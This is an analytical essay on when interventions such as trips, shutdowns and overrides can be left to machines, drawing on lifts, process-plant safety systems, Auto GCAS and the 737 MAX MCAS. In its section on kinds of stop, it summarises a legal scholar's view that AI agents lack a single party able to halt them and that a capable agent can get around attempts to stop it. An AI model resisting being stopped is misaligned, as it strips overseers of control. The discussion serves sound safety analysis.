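# Automatic intervention and human judgement in complex socio-technical systems

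## What does it mean to automate an intervention?

An intervention is an act that stops, corrects or overrules the ordinary operation of a system. Examples include an operator shutting down a reactor, an exchange suspending trading in a share, and a court quashing an official's decision. In some systems, a person decides each time whether to intervene. In others, a designer has fixed a trigger, the condition that sets off the intervention, and a machine acts as soon as that condition is met. Engineers call such an automatic stop a trip.

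Control engineers have long asked when an automatic trip is enough and when a system needs an overseer (a person with the authority to intervene). The question takes a different form in socio-technical systems, whose behaviour depends on people and organisations as well as machines. Unlike a lift, which is mostly machinery, a hospital, stock exchange or welfare office consists mostly of people who follow, bend and argue over procedures.

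Designers can automate a complex socio-technical system's ordinary work, the decision to interrupt that work, or both. The method is the same for both. Designers take decisions that belonged to people, specify them precisely and build them into a system, as *The dynamics of belief* (Beggs and Tucker, 2022) describes. But automating the ordinary work does not automate the decision to interrupt it. In Beggs and Tucker's example, a domestic heating controller keeps a house warm with nobody watching, but when its actions have no effect, it lights a fault lamp and the household waits for a technician. Many railways have the reverse arrangement, in which a person drives the train and the brakes come on automatically if it passes a red signal.

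Industry has mostly automated ordinary work first and left interruptions to a person. Bainbridge (1983), writing on industrial process control, called this the "classic" approach. The operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions, so a plant whose daily running is almost wholly automatic can still depend on one person's judgement when they occur. Bainbridge argued that this kind of automation may expand the problems with the human operator that its designers had hoped to remove. *Supervisory Control Systems* (National Research Council, 1983) described a growing class of jobs whose holders had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

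### Five steps, and a lift

An intervention has five steps. Someone or something must detect that the system is departing from what it should do, diagnose the cause, decide on a response, carry it out, and restart the system afterwards. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a similar division earlier in *Automation*, splitting the supervision of a machine into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. The five steps expand the middle of his list by separating the decision to intervene from its execution and adding the restart, which he did not list separately.

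Designers can automate each step without the others, and an ordinary passenger lift combines automated and manual steps in several ways. For example, if the car exceeds its rated speed, a speed-sensing device called a governor trips a switch that opens the safety circuit, and an emergency brake on the main drive stops the car. Detection, decision and execution are all automatic, and there is no diagnosis, because the switch works the same way whatever made the car run fast. Technical Safety BC's *Tripped overspeed governor electrical switch initates emergency stop; entraps elevator passenger* records a 2018 case in Coquitlam, British Columbia, in which the switch tripped during travel and the car stopped with one person inside. Service staff then moved the car by hand and let the passenger out.

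A car held by its brake is in a safe state, a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm, but the passenger is still stuck inside the car. If the switch opens while the car is running at its proper speed, this is a false trip, a trip when there was no real hazard, and the passenger waits just as long.

A patent document held by the European Patent Office describes a governor switch that cuts the power to the motor, and the lift cannot run again until the switch is reset. There is a good reason to keep a person involved in the restart even when the stop is automatic. The governor can stop the lift on a sign that something is wrong, without a diagnosis, but a safe restart requires some assurance that the cause has gone, and that means diagnosing it.

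In a fire, a second intervention, the recall, sends the lift cars to a chosen floor and takes them out of ordinary use. The Orange County Fire Authority (OCFA) in California requires lifts to be designed so that smoke detectors in the lobby, the shaft or the machine room start the recall automatically and firefighters can also start it with a key switch. The lift makes the same journey in either case, so when firefighters use the switch, a person performs the first three steps and the machine still performs the fourth. The safety code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2007) calls for a three-position key switch, marked RESET, OFF and ON, that cannot change position without a deliberate act by the user.

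Even diagnosis can be automated if the question is narrow enough. The City of Las Vegas' *Elevator Configurations* explains that an alarm on the first floor typically sends the cars to an alternate floor, while an alarm on any other floor sends them to the first. The system only has to detect whether the fire is on the floor where passengers would normally get out. The guide also describes a control that reacts to heat or smoke in the shaft or machine room at a lower temperature than the sprinklers do. It brings the car to a floor, opens the doors and cuts the power before the sprinklers start, which a person could hardly be relied on to do in time.

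### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known attempt to measure how much of a task a machine has taken over comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Human divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and no robot of the time could do a one-off job alone. Fixed automation suited the undersea tasks that were the same every time, but many tasks varied. The practical solution was to let a computer handle short stretches of work under a human supervisor who could step in.

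To describe the possible divisions of labour, Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, they run roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
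6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for interventions because it changes what happens when nobody responds. Suppose a monitoring program proposes to shut down a pump while the overseer is away. The pump keeps running at level 5 but stops at level 6. Which level is better depends on whether a needless shutdown or a missed one does more damage.

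The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" mark much the same boundary. Human Rights Watch used them in 2012 to classify weapons. With a human in the loop, a person must start each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person may abort the action. A human out of the loop has no part in the action. The phrases are ambiguous unless the writer specifies which loop. A person on the loop of a machine's ordinary work holds the power to intervene. If a designer automates that intervention too, the designer must again choose between requiring a person to approve the stop and only allowing a person to cancel it.

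*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers software that shares the work of exploring data with its user, still sorts systems by the ten levels. It found only five of the ten in use. At the highest of these, the system acts by itself and then informs the human. The review stresses that the right level depends on the task, the users and the circumstances. In the car industry, the standards body SAE has its own scale, from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes a "conditional" grade on that scale at which the car does all the driving within defined scenarios and returns control to the human when an intervention is needed, which gives the driver the same role as Bainbridge's operator.

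Sheridan had misgivings about this success, remarking in 2000 that readers had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. His later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the levels were a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and that they were never intended in the original report as design guidance. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls the scale "mind-limiting". A single line from human control to computer control implies that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman puts them on two separate axes and argues that designers should aim for a high degree of both. The lift supports his argument, at least for small systems, because its fire recall starts without human action and a firefighter with the right key can still take the car wherever it is needed.

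Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can then pick a different level of automation for each stage, rather than one level for the whole task. A hospital might fully automate the collection of a patient's readings, have a computer suggest what they mean, and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

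The four stages correspond to the first four steps of an intervention. The restart has no stage of its own, but one can treat it as another pass through all four, with new information to gather and a new choice to make. It deserves separate mention here because many systems that stop automatically do not restart automatically. A single number for the whole system would hide this difference. The overspeed stop in Coquitlam would score near the top of the ten levels until the car halted and near the bottom afterwards.

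### Who overrides whom

An override is an intervention that replaces a decision a person or a machine has already made. When a motor overheats and a fuse blows, that is an intervention but not an override, because it doesn't replace an earlier decision.

Overrides can go in either direction, and the fire recall includes both. If a passenger presses the button for the ninth floor and a detector then picks up smoke, the machine overrides the passenger by closing the doors and sending the car to the main floor, as the City of San Diego's *Elevator Controls* describes. When firefighters arrive, they override the machine by turning their key and sending the car up again. The order of precedence is deliberate, with firefighters ranked above the detector and the detector above passengers.

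Trouble comes when the ranking is wrong or the people involved do not know what it is. In 1994 China Airlines Flight 140 was approaching Nagoya when its go-around system, which abandons a landing and makes the aircraft climb, became active. The pilots tried to continue the landing by hand, but the automatic system was programmed to give its own commands priority over theirs in that situation, and the conflict ended in a stall and a crash. The autopilot for that type of aircraft was later reprogrammed never to ignore a manual override. Either ranking can be defended in the abstract, since pilots also make mistakes that a machine could correct, but the crew needed to know which one was in force.

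In a socio-technical system, a machine's override often affects people who never used the machine. A program that blocks a payment overrides the clerk's approval and also affects the family expecting the money. Unlike a lift car stopped by its brake, the family may respond by complaining, borrowing, appealing or finding a way round the block, and each response changes the situation that the trigger was meant for.

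### The thesis in two strengths

How far designers can automate the decision step depends on whether they can write it as what lawyers call a rule or as a standard. A rule, such as "stop at 7%", fixes the response in advance. A standard, such as "stop if unsafe", leaves its application to judgement. Someone who applies a standard usually has discretion, the authority to choose among responses by judging the case when no rule fixes the answer. For example, a lift's governor applies a rule, while a firefighter applies a standard when deciding whether the shaft is clear enough to ride in.

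Automating a decision by rule still requires discretion, but people exercise it earlier, when they set the rule. Somebody chose 7% over 6% without knowing the cases to which the figure would apply. Machine learning makes the role of rules slightly less clear, because a program trained on past cases can score how fraudulent a payment looks although nobody wrote down what fraud looks like. But if payments stop automatically above a certain score, that cut-off is still a rule that a person had to pick.

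The strong form of the thesis under examination is that nobody can fully automate override decisions in systems made up of many people. The weak form is that the drawbacks of automating them usually outweigh the benefits. Both forms are accompanied by the claim that designers can safely automate interventions in simple, predictable systems.

A welfare office can program its computers to freeze every payment once fraud alerts pass a certain number, so "cannot" in the strong form has to mean that no such trigger would do the job for which the office wanted an override. If one person pressing a restart button were enough to make an intervention less than "fully" automated, the thesis would be true of almost everything, including lifts. The version worth testing concerns the third step, the decision whether to override and how. A single system with many people in it, in which a fixed trigger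 made that decision acceptably over a long period, would count heavily against this version.

Assessing the weak form means weighing a trigger's speed, consistency and savings on overseers' wages against its false trips, the hazards it misses and the harm to people it wrongly overrules. The trigger has to be compared with overseers as they are, including Bainbridge's operator with too little to do, so a trigger that performs badly may still be the better choice if the person performs worse. Because the weak form includes the word "usually", no single success or failure can prove or refute it.

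Beggs and Tucker give the general reason to expect physical and social systems to differ. They write that problems in automatic physical systems can almost always be discovered, understood and resolved in some way, thanks to centuries of science and engineering, whereas personal and social settings resist neat theories and keep changing. This is the starting assumption of a theoretical paper and is not supported by measurements, so it needs checking against cases.

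The companion claim depends on what we count as part of the system. A lift's machinery is simple and predictable enough for a switch to stop it, but a burning building with forty people inside is not, so fire codes require a key that lets a person take control of the lift.

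## When can an intervention safely be left to a machine?

A lift's governor stops the car without anybody's approval. This suits a lift because a needless stop only delays passengers, while failing to stop could kill them. In many other systems the two mistakes are closer in seriousness, and it may be worth having a person check the signal before the system stops. A short calculation shows how good that person has to be at judging the signal.

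### What a second look costs

Suppose a monitoring system signals a hazard, and the hazard is real with probability p. A real hazard causes a loss of L if it isn't stopped. The designer can let the signal shut down the process automatically, or send it to a reviewer who decides whether to shut the process down.

If a trip averts all of L, then tripping costs nothing when the hazard is real, and the whole expense comes from false trips. Write C for the cost of one false trip. The average cost per signal is:

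cost of tripping = (1 − p)C

A reviewer recognises a share s of the false alarms, so only the remaining 1 − s lead to a needless stop. But a real hazard does some harm, D, while it waits for the reviewer. The reviewer also dismisses a share m of the real hazards by mistake, and each of those costs the full L. This gives:

cost of review = p(D + mL) + (1 − p)(1 − s)C

Putting the two together, the trip is cheaper whenever:

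(1 − p)sC < p(D + mL)

The left side is what the reviewer saves by catching false alarms, and the right side is what the reviewer loses by being slow or wrong about real ones.

Some invented figures illustrate how easily the answer changes. In this example, one signal in ten is real (p = 0.1), an unstopped hazard costs 1,000,000 and a false trip costs 10,000. The reviewer misses 5% of real hazards (m = 0.05) and catches 90% of false alarms (s = 0.9). Tripping on every signal costs an average of 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000 per signal. If waiting does no harm, review costs 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 for missed hazards plus 0.9 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 900 for the remaining false trips, or 5,900 in total.

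| Illustrative case | Tripping | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting does no harm (D = 0) | 9,000 | 5,900 |
| Waiting costs 50,000 | 9,000 | 10,900 |
| Waiting costs 50,000 and a false trip costs 500,000 | 450,000 | 55,000 |

In the middle row, the reviewer is as skilled as before. With these figures, the delay alone makes tripping the better choice once D passes 31,000. In the bottom row, false trips are so expensive that the delay hardly matters. Tripping costs 450,000, while ignoring the signal would cost only pL, or 100,000. An automatic stop can therefore be worse than no protection, even when it works as designed.

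The result also depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer is Bainbridge's underemployed operator, who misses 30% of real hazards and catches only half of the false alarms, review costs 34,500 even if waiting does no harm, compared with 9,000 for the trip. The case for human review in the top row therefore holds only if the reviewer is attentive.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a more general test of the same kind. It chooses the human or the machine, whichever has the higher expected value, given each one's probabilities of misses and false alarms, the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. The simpler test above leaves out hazards that never produce a signal, the reviewer's wages, and the losses caused by justified stops. It also treats its inputs as known, which is a large assumption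 for a new system and a larger one for a system whose users respond to being stopped.

### Six conditions for leaving it to a trip

Each term in the comparison corresponds to something a designer should check before removing the reviewer. These checks give six conditions: the hazard can be measured, a safe state is known, false trips do little harm, people have too little time to intervene, the environment is stable, and nobody is gaming the trigger.

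A hazard is measurable in the relevant sense when a sensor can detect something closely correlated with it. The governor measures the car's speed, and excess speed is itself the danger. A heart-rate alarm detects danger less directly. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, point out that marathon runners can have resting heart rates below the alarm thresholds of many hospitals, so the alarms go off constantly. The monitor measures the runner's pulse correctly, but a slow pulse means something different in this patient, so p is close to zero however accurate the sensor is. A nurse who knows that the patient runs marathons can immediately recognise why the pulse is slow.

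The assumption that a trip averts all of L holds only if the designer knows a safe state and the trip reliably reaches it. Even an escalator does not quite meet this condition. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the red button beside an escalator as its example of the simplest stopping mechanism, where the hazard is visible and no one needs permission to press the button. Pressing it is generally safe, but the steps stop immediately, so a needless stop can injure riders. That injury belongs in C, along with lost time and the work of restarting.

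Sometimes people have too little time to act. Shneiderman lists airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators as devices that must act too quickly for people to control them, and argues that they need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use because the consequences of failure are so serious. In the comparison, D is then almost as high as L, so even a reviewer who makes no mistakes is little better than no reviewer if the decision comes too late.

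People do not always act, even when they have enough time. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. A sensor able to recognise a trapped person would not have depended on a rider to act, but it would have had to distinguish him from a dropped coat or a child sitting down.

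A stable environment matters because designers estimate p, L and C from past experience, and a trigger keeps applying those estimates after they have gone out of date. Shneiderman observes that tasks can pass to computers as their settings become standardised, and gives lift shafts as an example. He contrasts this with Google Flu Trends, a program meant to predict influenza outbreaks so that health officials could assign resources. It worked at first, but later failed without anyone attacking it, because its programmers had not anticipated changes in search algorithms, users' behaviour and the wider setting. Google eventually withdrew the website.

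This instability is worse when people can game the trigger. A bearing heats up the same way whatever temperature engineers choose for the alarm, but a person who knows that a bank examines transfers above a certain amount can send two smaller ones, and a trader who expects a halt can sell before it comes. p then depends partly on where the designer put the trigger, so a measurement made beforehand may no longer hold once the trigger is in place.

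These conditions can partly make up for one another. An airbag that inflates for no reason can hurt the driver badly, but carmakers still automate it because no driver could press a button during a crash. When human response is slow but false trips are harmful, only an estimate of both can show which matters more. The absence of a safe state is harder to make up for, because speed and accuracy are of little use if nobody knows what a stop will do.

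### How process plants trip

Refineries and chemical plants come close to meeting all six conditions. Tank levels and vessel pressures can be measured, and the liquid in a tank cannot deliberately mislead a gauge as a human adversary might. Engineers can usually specify a safe state in advance, although Perez classes the shutdown of a process plant as "sequenced", unlike the simple stop of an escalator. They also calculate how often an automatic stop will fail.

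The equipment is called a safety instrumented system, and the international standard for it in the process industries is IEC 61511. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, where an ordinary control system regulates how fast a storage tank fills. If its control valve opens by mistake, the tank may overflow, so the plant has a separate level sensor, shutdown valve, and logic unit that compares the sensor's reading with a limit. Without this separation, a fault in the control system would disable the protection just when the plant needs it.

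The failures that worry engineers most are the hidden ones. A sensor stuck at a normal reading looks just like a healthy sensor until the tank overfills or somebody tests it. Let λ be the rate of such failures per year and T the time between tests. For small values of λT, the chance that a single channel (one sensor with its connections, say) has already failed t years after its last test is about λt. This chance starts at zero and climbs to λT just before the next test, so its average is:

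one channel: λT/2

With two channels, either of which can trip the plant, protection is lost only when both have failed. The chance of that at time t is about (λt)², and averaging it over the interval gives:

one out of two: (λT)²/3

A third arrangement has three channels and trips when any two agree. Protection is lost once two of the three have failed. There are three possible pairs, each contributing (λT)²/3, so the total is:

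two out of three: (λT)²

If each channel has a hidden failure rate of 0.02 a year, or one failure every fifty years, and is tested once a year, a single channel is out of action on average 1% of the time. One-out-of-two voting reduces this to about 0.013%, or one chance in 7,500 of failing when the plant needs it, and two-out-of-three voting reduces it to 0.04%, or one in 2,500. All three results assume that the channels are identical and fail independently, that engineers test them together, and that repairs take negligible time. They exclude shared causes of failure, such as a wrong calibration or a corrosive fluid that damages every sensor at once.

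On these figures, two out of three needs an extra sensor and misses three times as many hazards as one out of two, but it causes fewer false trips. If either of two sensors can shut down the plant, either can also do so by mistake, so there are twice as many false trips as with a single sensor. If two of three must agree, one faulty sensor cannot shut down the plant alone. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) illustrates the trade-off with two shutdown valves in one pipe. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, but both must stay open for the plant to keep running, so adding the second valve makes emergency shutdown more reliable and normal operation less reliable.

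Ye also supplies formulas for the false-trip rate, including shared causes. Suppose each channel gives a false signal at the same rate of 0.02 a year, a repair takes 72 hours, and one failure in ten, whether hidden or false, affects every channel together. The comparison then looks quite different:

| Arrangement | Average chance of missing a hazard, independent failures only | The same, with one failure in ten shared | False trips per year, with one failure in ten shared |
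|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| One out of two | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | 0.04 |
| Two out of three | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 0.002 |

When shared causes are included, they account for most of the missed hazards in both voting arrangements, and the two become almost equally likely to miss a hazard. Lundteigen and Rausand give a similar example, in which shared causes make up about 87% of the failure probability of a two-out-of-three system. The arrangements still differ greatly in false trips, with one every 25 years for one-out-of-two voting and about one every 500 years for two-out-of-three. A plant with a hundred such functions would have four needless shutdowns a year with one-out-of-two voting and one every five years with two-out-of-three.

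Adding more copies of the same sensor gives limited protection. To improve on this, a designer has to use sensors that have less in common, such as different makes or sensors that measure different quantities, because these are less likely to fail together.

Needless shutdowns can also reduce safety in two ways, according to Ye. Operators who have seen a trip go off repeatedly for no reason lose trust in it and may bypass it, sometimes permanently. Each false trip also forces people to investigate and restart the process, which creates more chances for error than keeping it running. IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false trips for each safety function. Ye complains that safety engineers often neglect this requirement because they are preoccupied with the probability of failure on demand, and that the standard gives no formula for calculating the rate.

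The mathematics covers only the reliability of the trip equipment. In one of Ye's examples, the system acts when the pressure reaches 48 bar, and the formulas give the chance that the sensors, logic unit and valves will respond at that pressure. As with any rule, people have to work out beforehand whether 48 bar is the right figure and whether the plant could fail in a way that a pressure sensor would not detect.

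### Taking the controls from a pilot

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so an automatic intervention has to steer it to safety. The United States Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this when a fighter pilot is about to fly into the ground. It overrides the pilot, taking control in seconds.

Automatic ground collision avoidance is designed to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft flies into terrain. These crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (Air Force News Agency, 2012) reports 34 such F-16 accidents, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004. Often the pilot has lost track of which way is up, or has fainted in a tight turn because the acceleration drained blood from the brain.

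Earlier systems warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain why this was not enough: an unconscious pilot cannot respond, a disoriented one may respond wrongly, and frequent false alarms lead pilots to distrust the warning. A warning relies on human review, and here the reviewer is the pilot, who may be the reason for the emergency.

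Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares it with a digital terrain map. When a crash is imminent, Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery*, the system prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. By the autumn of 2010, the test programme had made 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures.

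The designers gave most thought to timing, because a recovery that starts too early interferes with pilots who fly low on purpose, and one that starts too late fails to clear the ground. To find out how early was too early, the test team had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between when a recovery stops being a nuisance and when it can no longer clear the ground. Previous efforts had used height above the ground, but time works better because a height that is comfortable in level flight can be fatal in a dive.

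Aviation Today (2018) gives 1.5 seconds as the last point at which an alert pilot could still prevent the crash. If the pilot has not reacted by then, the system treats the situation as an emergency. The pilot's inaction is part of the evidence, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. By waiting until the last moment, the system filters out most of the cases in which the pilot had the flight under control. In the cost comparison, p is therefore high when the trigger is met, and nobody has time for a second look.

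The design requirements for Auto GCAS are, in order of priority, to avoid harming the pilot or aircraft, to avoid impeding the pilot, and to avoid a collision. Collision avoidance ranks last, even though it is the system's purpose, because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off and would soon do so if it kept taking the controls during low-level missions. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the avoidance of false alarms had done most to earn their trust. The pilots also valued two arrows on the display that close towards each other as a recovery approaches, and a manoeuvre much like the one they had learned in training. Fifteen test pilots are a small and unusual group, but their answers agree with what Ye reports about operators bypassing trips.

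The automatic ground collision avoidance system has a good record in service. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's own account, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Shapiro recounts a case in which a student fainted in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The system pulled it out of the dive with less than four seconds left before it would have hit the ground, while his instructor was calling over the radio for him to recover. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

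Both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and a count of saves does not show how often the system took over unnecessarily. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool, and that even the helpful arrows could encourage them to fly closer to the ground. Shapiro cites an Air Force forecast, based on past accident rates, of 10 lives saved over the remaining service life of the F-16. Lockheed Martin's count already exceeds that forecast. The most likely explanation is that the forecast was cautious, but the count does not separate out any saves that bolder flying made necessary.

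The environment matters more than this record might suggest. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* reports that a version of such a system built for NASA's research software prevented 98.5% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. When checked against recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, however, it produced needless activations in over 30% of them, especially around airports, where aircraft coming in to land have good reason to fly towards the ground. Much the same protection that suits a fighter is thus a nuisance on other flights. In 2018 Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no plans to put such a system on their airliners in the near future.

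Automatic emergency braking in cars follows a similar design. A radar or camera measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how quickly the gap is closing, and the system typically warns the driver before applying the brakes. Shneiderman lists slowing a car as it approaches the vehicle in front among the modest changes that can improve safety without waiting for fully self-driving cars. Two of the conditions are clearly met, since the hazard is measurable and the driver may have only a second or two to react.

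The other conditions hold less well for cars than for a fighter above a mapped mountain. Other road users move, and a sensor that measures the gap cannot detect whether the driver is about to steer round the obstacle. Stopping is safe at the back of a queue but may not be on a motorway with a lorry close behind, so a false activation can cause the kind of collision the system is meant to prevent. These are reasons to brake late and let the driver override the system, just as Auto GCAS acts late and lets the pilot override it. They also mean that success in slow traffic does not necessarily carry over to fast roads.

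### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best test of the six conditions is an automatic override on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down when the aircraft appeared to be pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, which can make the wings lose lift. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle between the wing and the airflow. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet.

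By the usual criteria for safe automation, MCAS should have been a good candidate. It had a narrow task and a simple trigger. The laws of aerodynamics are stable, and nobody was trying to deceive the sensor. A pilot close to a stall also has little time to react.

MCAS failed the test because of the harm a false activation could do and the state in which it left the aircraft. Pushing the nose down is a safe correction when an aircraft is close to a stall at altitude, but it leads an aircraft that is climbing normally after take-off towards the ground. The engineers of Auto GCAS had put "do no harm" ahead of preventing a collision, and a system held to that requirement could not have pushed a healthy airliner into a dive based on readings from a single angle-of-attack vane.

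If a false activation does as much harm as the hazard, then C = L. With p as the probability that the signal is real, the expected harm is (1 − p)L from acting on it and pL from ignoring it. Acting is therefore better only if the signal is real more than half the time. Airliners rarely come close to a stall, so even an occasional sensor fault can push p below one half. A highly reliable sensor can still produce mostly false signals if the event it detects is rarer than its failures.

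A voting rule that required two sensors to agree before MCAS acted would have prevented one broken vane from triggering it. Such a rule misses more real hazards than a single sensor does, so it is a poor choice for a tank that must not overflow, but it is sensible where a false activation can be as deadly as a missed one. The number of sensors and the voting rule must therefore depend on which mistake is worse.

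Shneiderman also points out that the designers believed MCAS could not fail, so the user manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. Boeing had in effect left pilots as the last reviewers of MCAS's decisions without telling them about the system. This made C larger, because a false activation is alarming if the crew recognises it and switches it off in a few seconds, but can be fatal if they have never heard of MCAS.

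MCAS had a simple trigger and acted on predictable physics, so it counts against the claim that designers can safely automate an intervention whenever the system is simple and predictable. The intervention must also do little damage when it is wrong, or someone who knows about it must be able to undo it in time.

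## Why do systems with many people resist full automation of intervention?

MCAS was unsafe even though it had a narrow task, stable physics and no adversary. A welfare office or a stock exchange lacks those advantages. Seven arguments from cybernetics, law, economics and sociology explain why fixed triggers tend to do badly in systems made up of many people. Few of the writers who made these arguments had automatic overrides in mind, so this section checks what each argument proves about overrides.

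### Four kinds of stop

Perez, a law professor, treats a stop as an institution that includes the people and procedures around the device. He asks what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping, and whose knowledge counts. He then distinguishes four kinds of stop. His examples are an escalator, a process plant, a railway and AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement.

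| Kind of stop | What it is possible to stop | Who may stop it | Evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (escalator) | The moving steps, at once | Anyone present | A hazard in plain sight | Anyone's |
| Sequenced (process plant) | The process, in a set order, because an abrupt halt is itself dangerous | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Limits fixed in advance by standards and licences | Certified experts and officials |
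| Networked (railway) | A train, with effects on the trains around it | Passengers can raise the alarm; drivers and controllers check it and can also act themselves | Signals that the rulebook defines for each role | Passengers', drivers' and controllers' |
| Distributed (AI agents) | Parts of the system, while other parts may keep running | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for a part | Mostly the company's own assessment, which the system can corrupt | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

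A worker who notices a leak in a process plant may not know what a sudden shutdown would do, so the law can leave that decision to someone else. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, but gave the power to order one to the qualified operator in charge of the unit.

Engineers can set many of a plant's limits in advance, but on a railway, several people each know only some of the relevant facts. With AI agents, there may be no single organisation that can halt the whole system, and Perez warns that a capable agent can also get around attempts to stop it, which a train cannot do.

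### More situations than responses

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he set out the law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are situations that call for different treatment. "Variety" here means the number of distinct states or actions available. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls the law "a very simple theorem of information theory".

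A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose a system can suffer d different disturbances and the controller has r responses. Assume also that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. At least one response must then serve for d/r or more of the disturbances, and each of those ends differently. So:

number of outcomes ≥ d/r

With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, there are at least 4 different outcomes. The controller needs 12 responses to bring all 12 disturbances to the same good outcome.

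This limit does not apply to a lift, because the assumption is false for its brake. The brake leaves the car stationary whatever made it run fast, so one response turns many disturbances into one outcome. If a response can do this for up to k disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls to d/(rk), which is one for the brake. This is why a safe state is so useful to a designer. Freezing a benefit payment has different results in different cases. It cuts off a fraudster, but it leaves an honest family without the rent and does not repair the database error that may have raised the alert.

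An automatic system can respond only to what it measures, even if designers give it a range of responses. Beggs and Tucker imagine a system that monitors an offender who must stay near home and avoid alcohol. If he strays, he has to see his probation officer, and if he drinks, he has to see a counsellor. If he does both, the system alerts the police. Borderline readings produce a warning, which gives him a chance to go home or stop drinking. But the system records only his position and blood alcohol, so it responds the same way whether he has gone to threaten a neighbour or taken his child to hospital.

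More responses are of little use without the information to choose between them. Ashby's later paper, *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, relates his law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove. An overseer who sees only a red or green light receives at most one bit of information from each reading, which is enough to tell two situations apart, regardless of how many responses are available.

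Ashby's law implies that a single automatic trip cannot handle disturbances that need different responses. It has no bearing on whether the controller must be a person. Ashby also did not think that control required complete knowledge, since *An Introduction to Cybernetics* deals with systems too large for anyone to specify fully.

### Cases nobody foresaw

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why lawmakers cannot provide for every situation in advance. His example was a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture". He argued that it arises because lawmakers do not know every future combination of facts, and because they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. Whoever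 banned vehicles wanted peace and quiet in the park, and had probably never weighed it against a child's enjoyment of a toy.

Hart added that lawmakers could settle everything beforehand if the world had a finite number of features and they knew them all. A storage tank with a level sensor comes close to meeting these conditions, but a city's benefit claimants differ in ways that lawmakers cannot fully know in advance.

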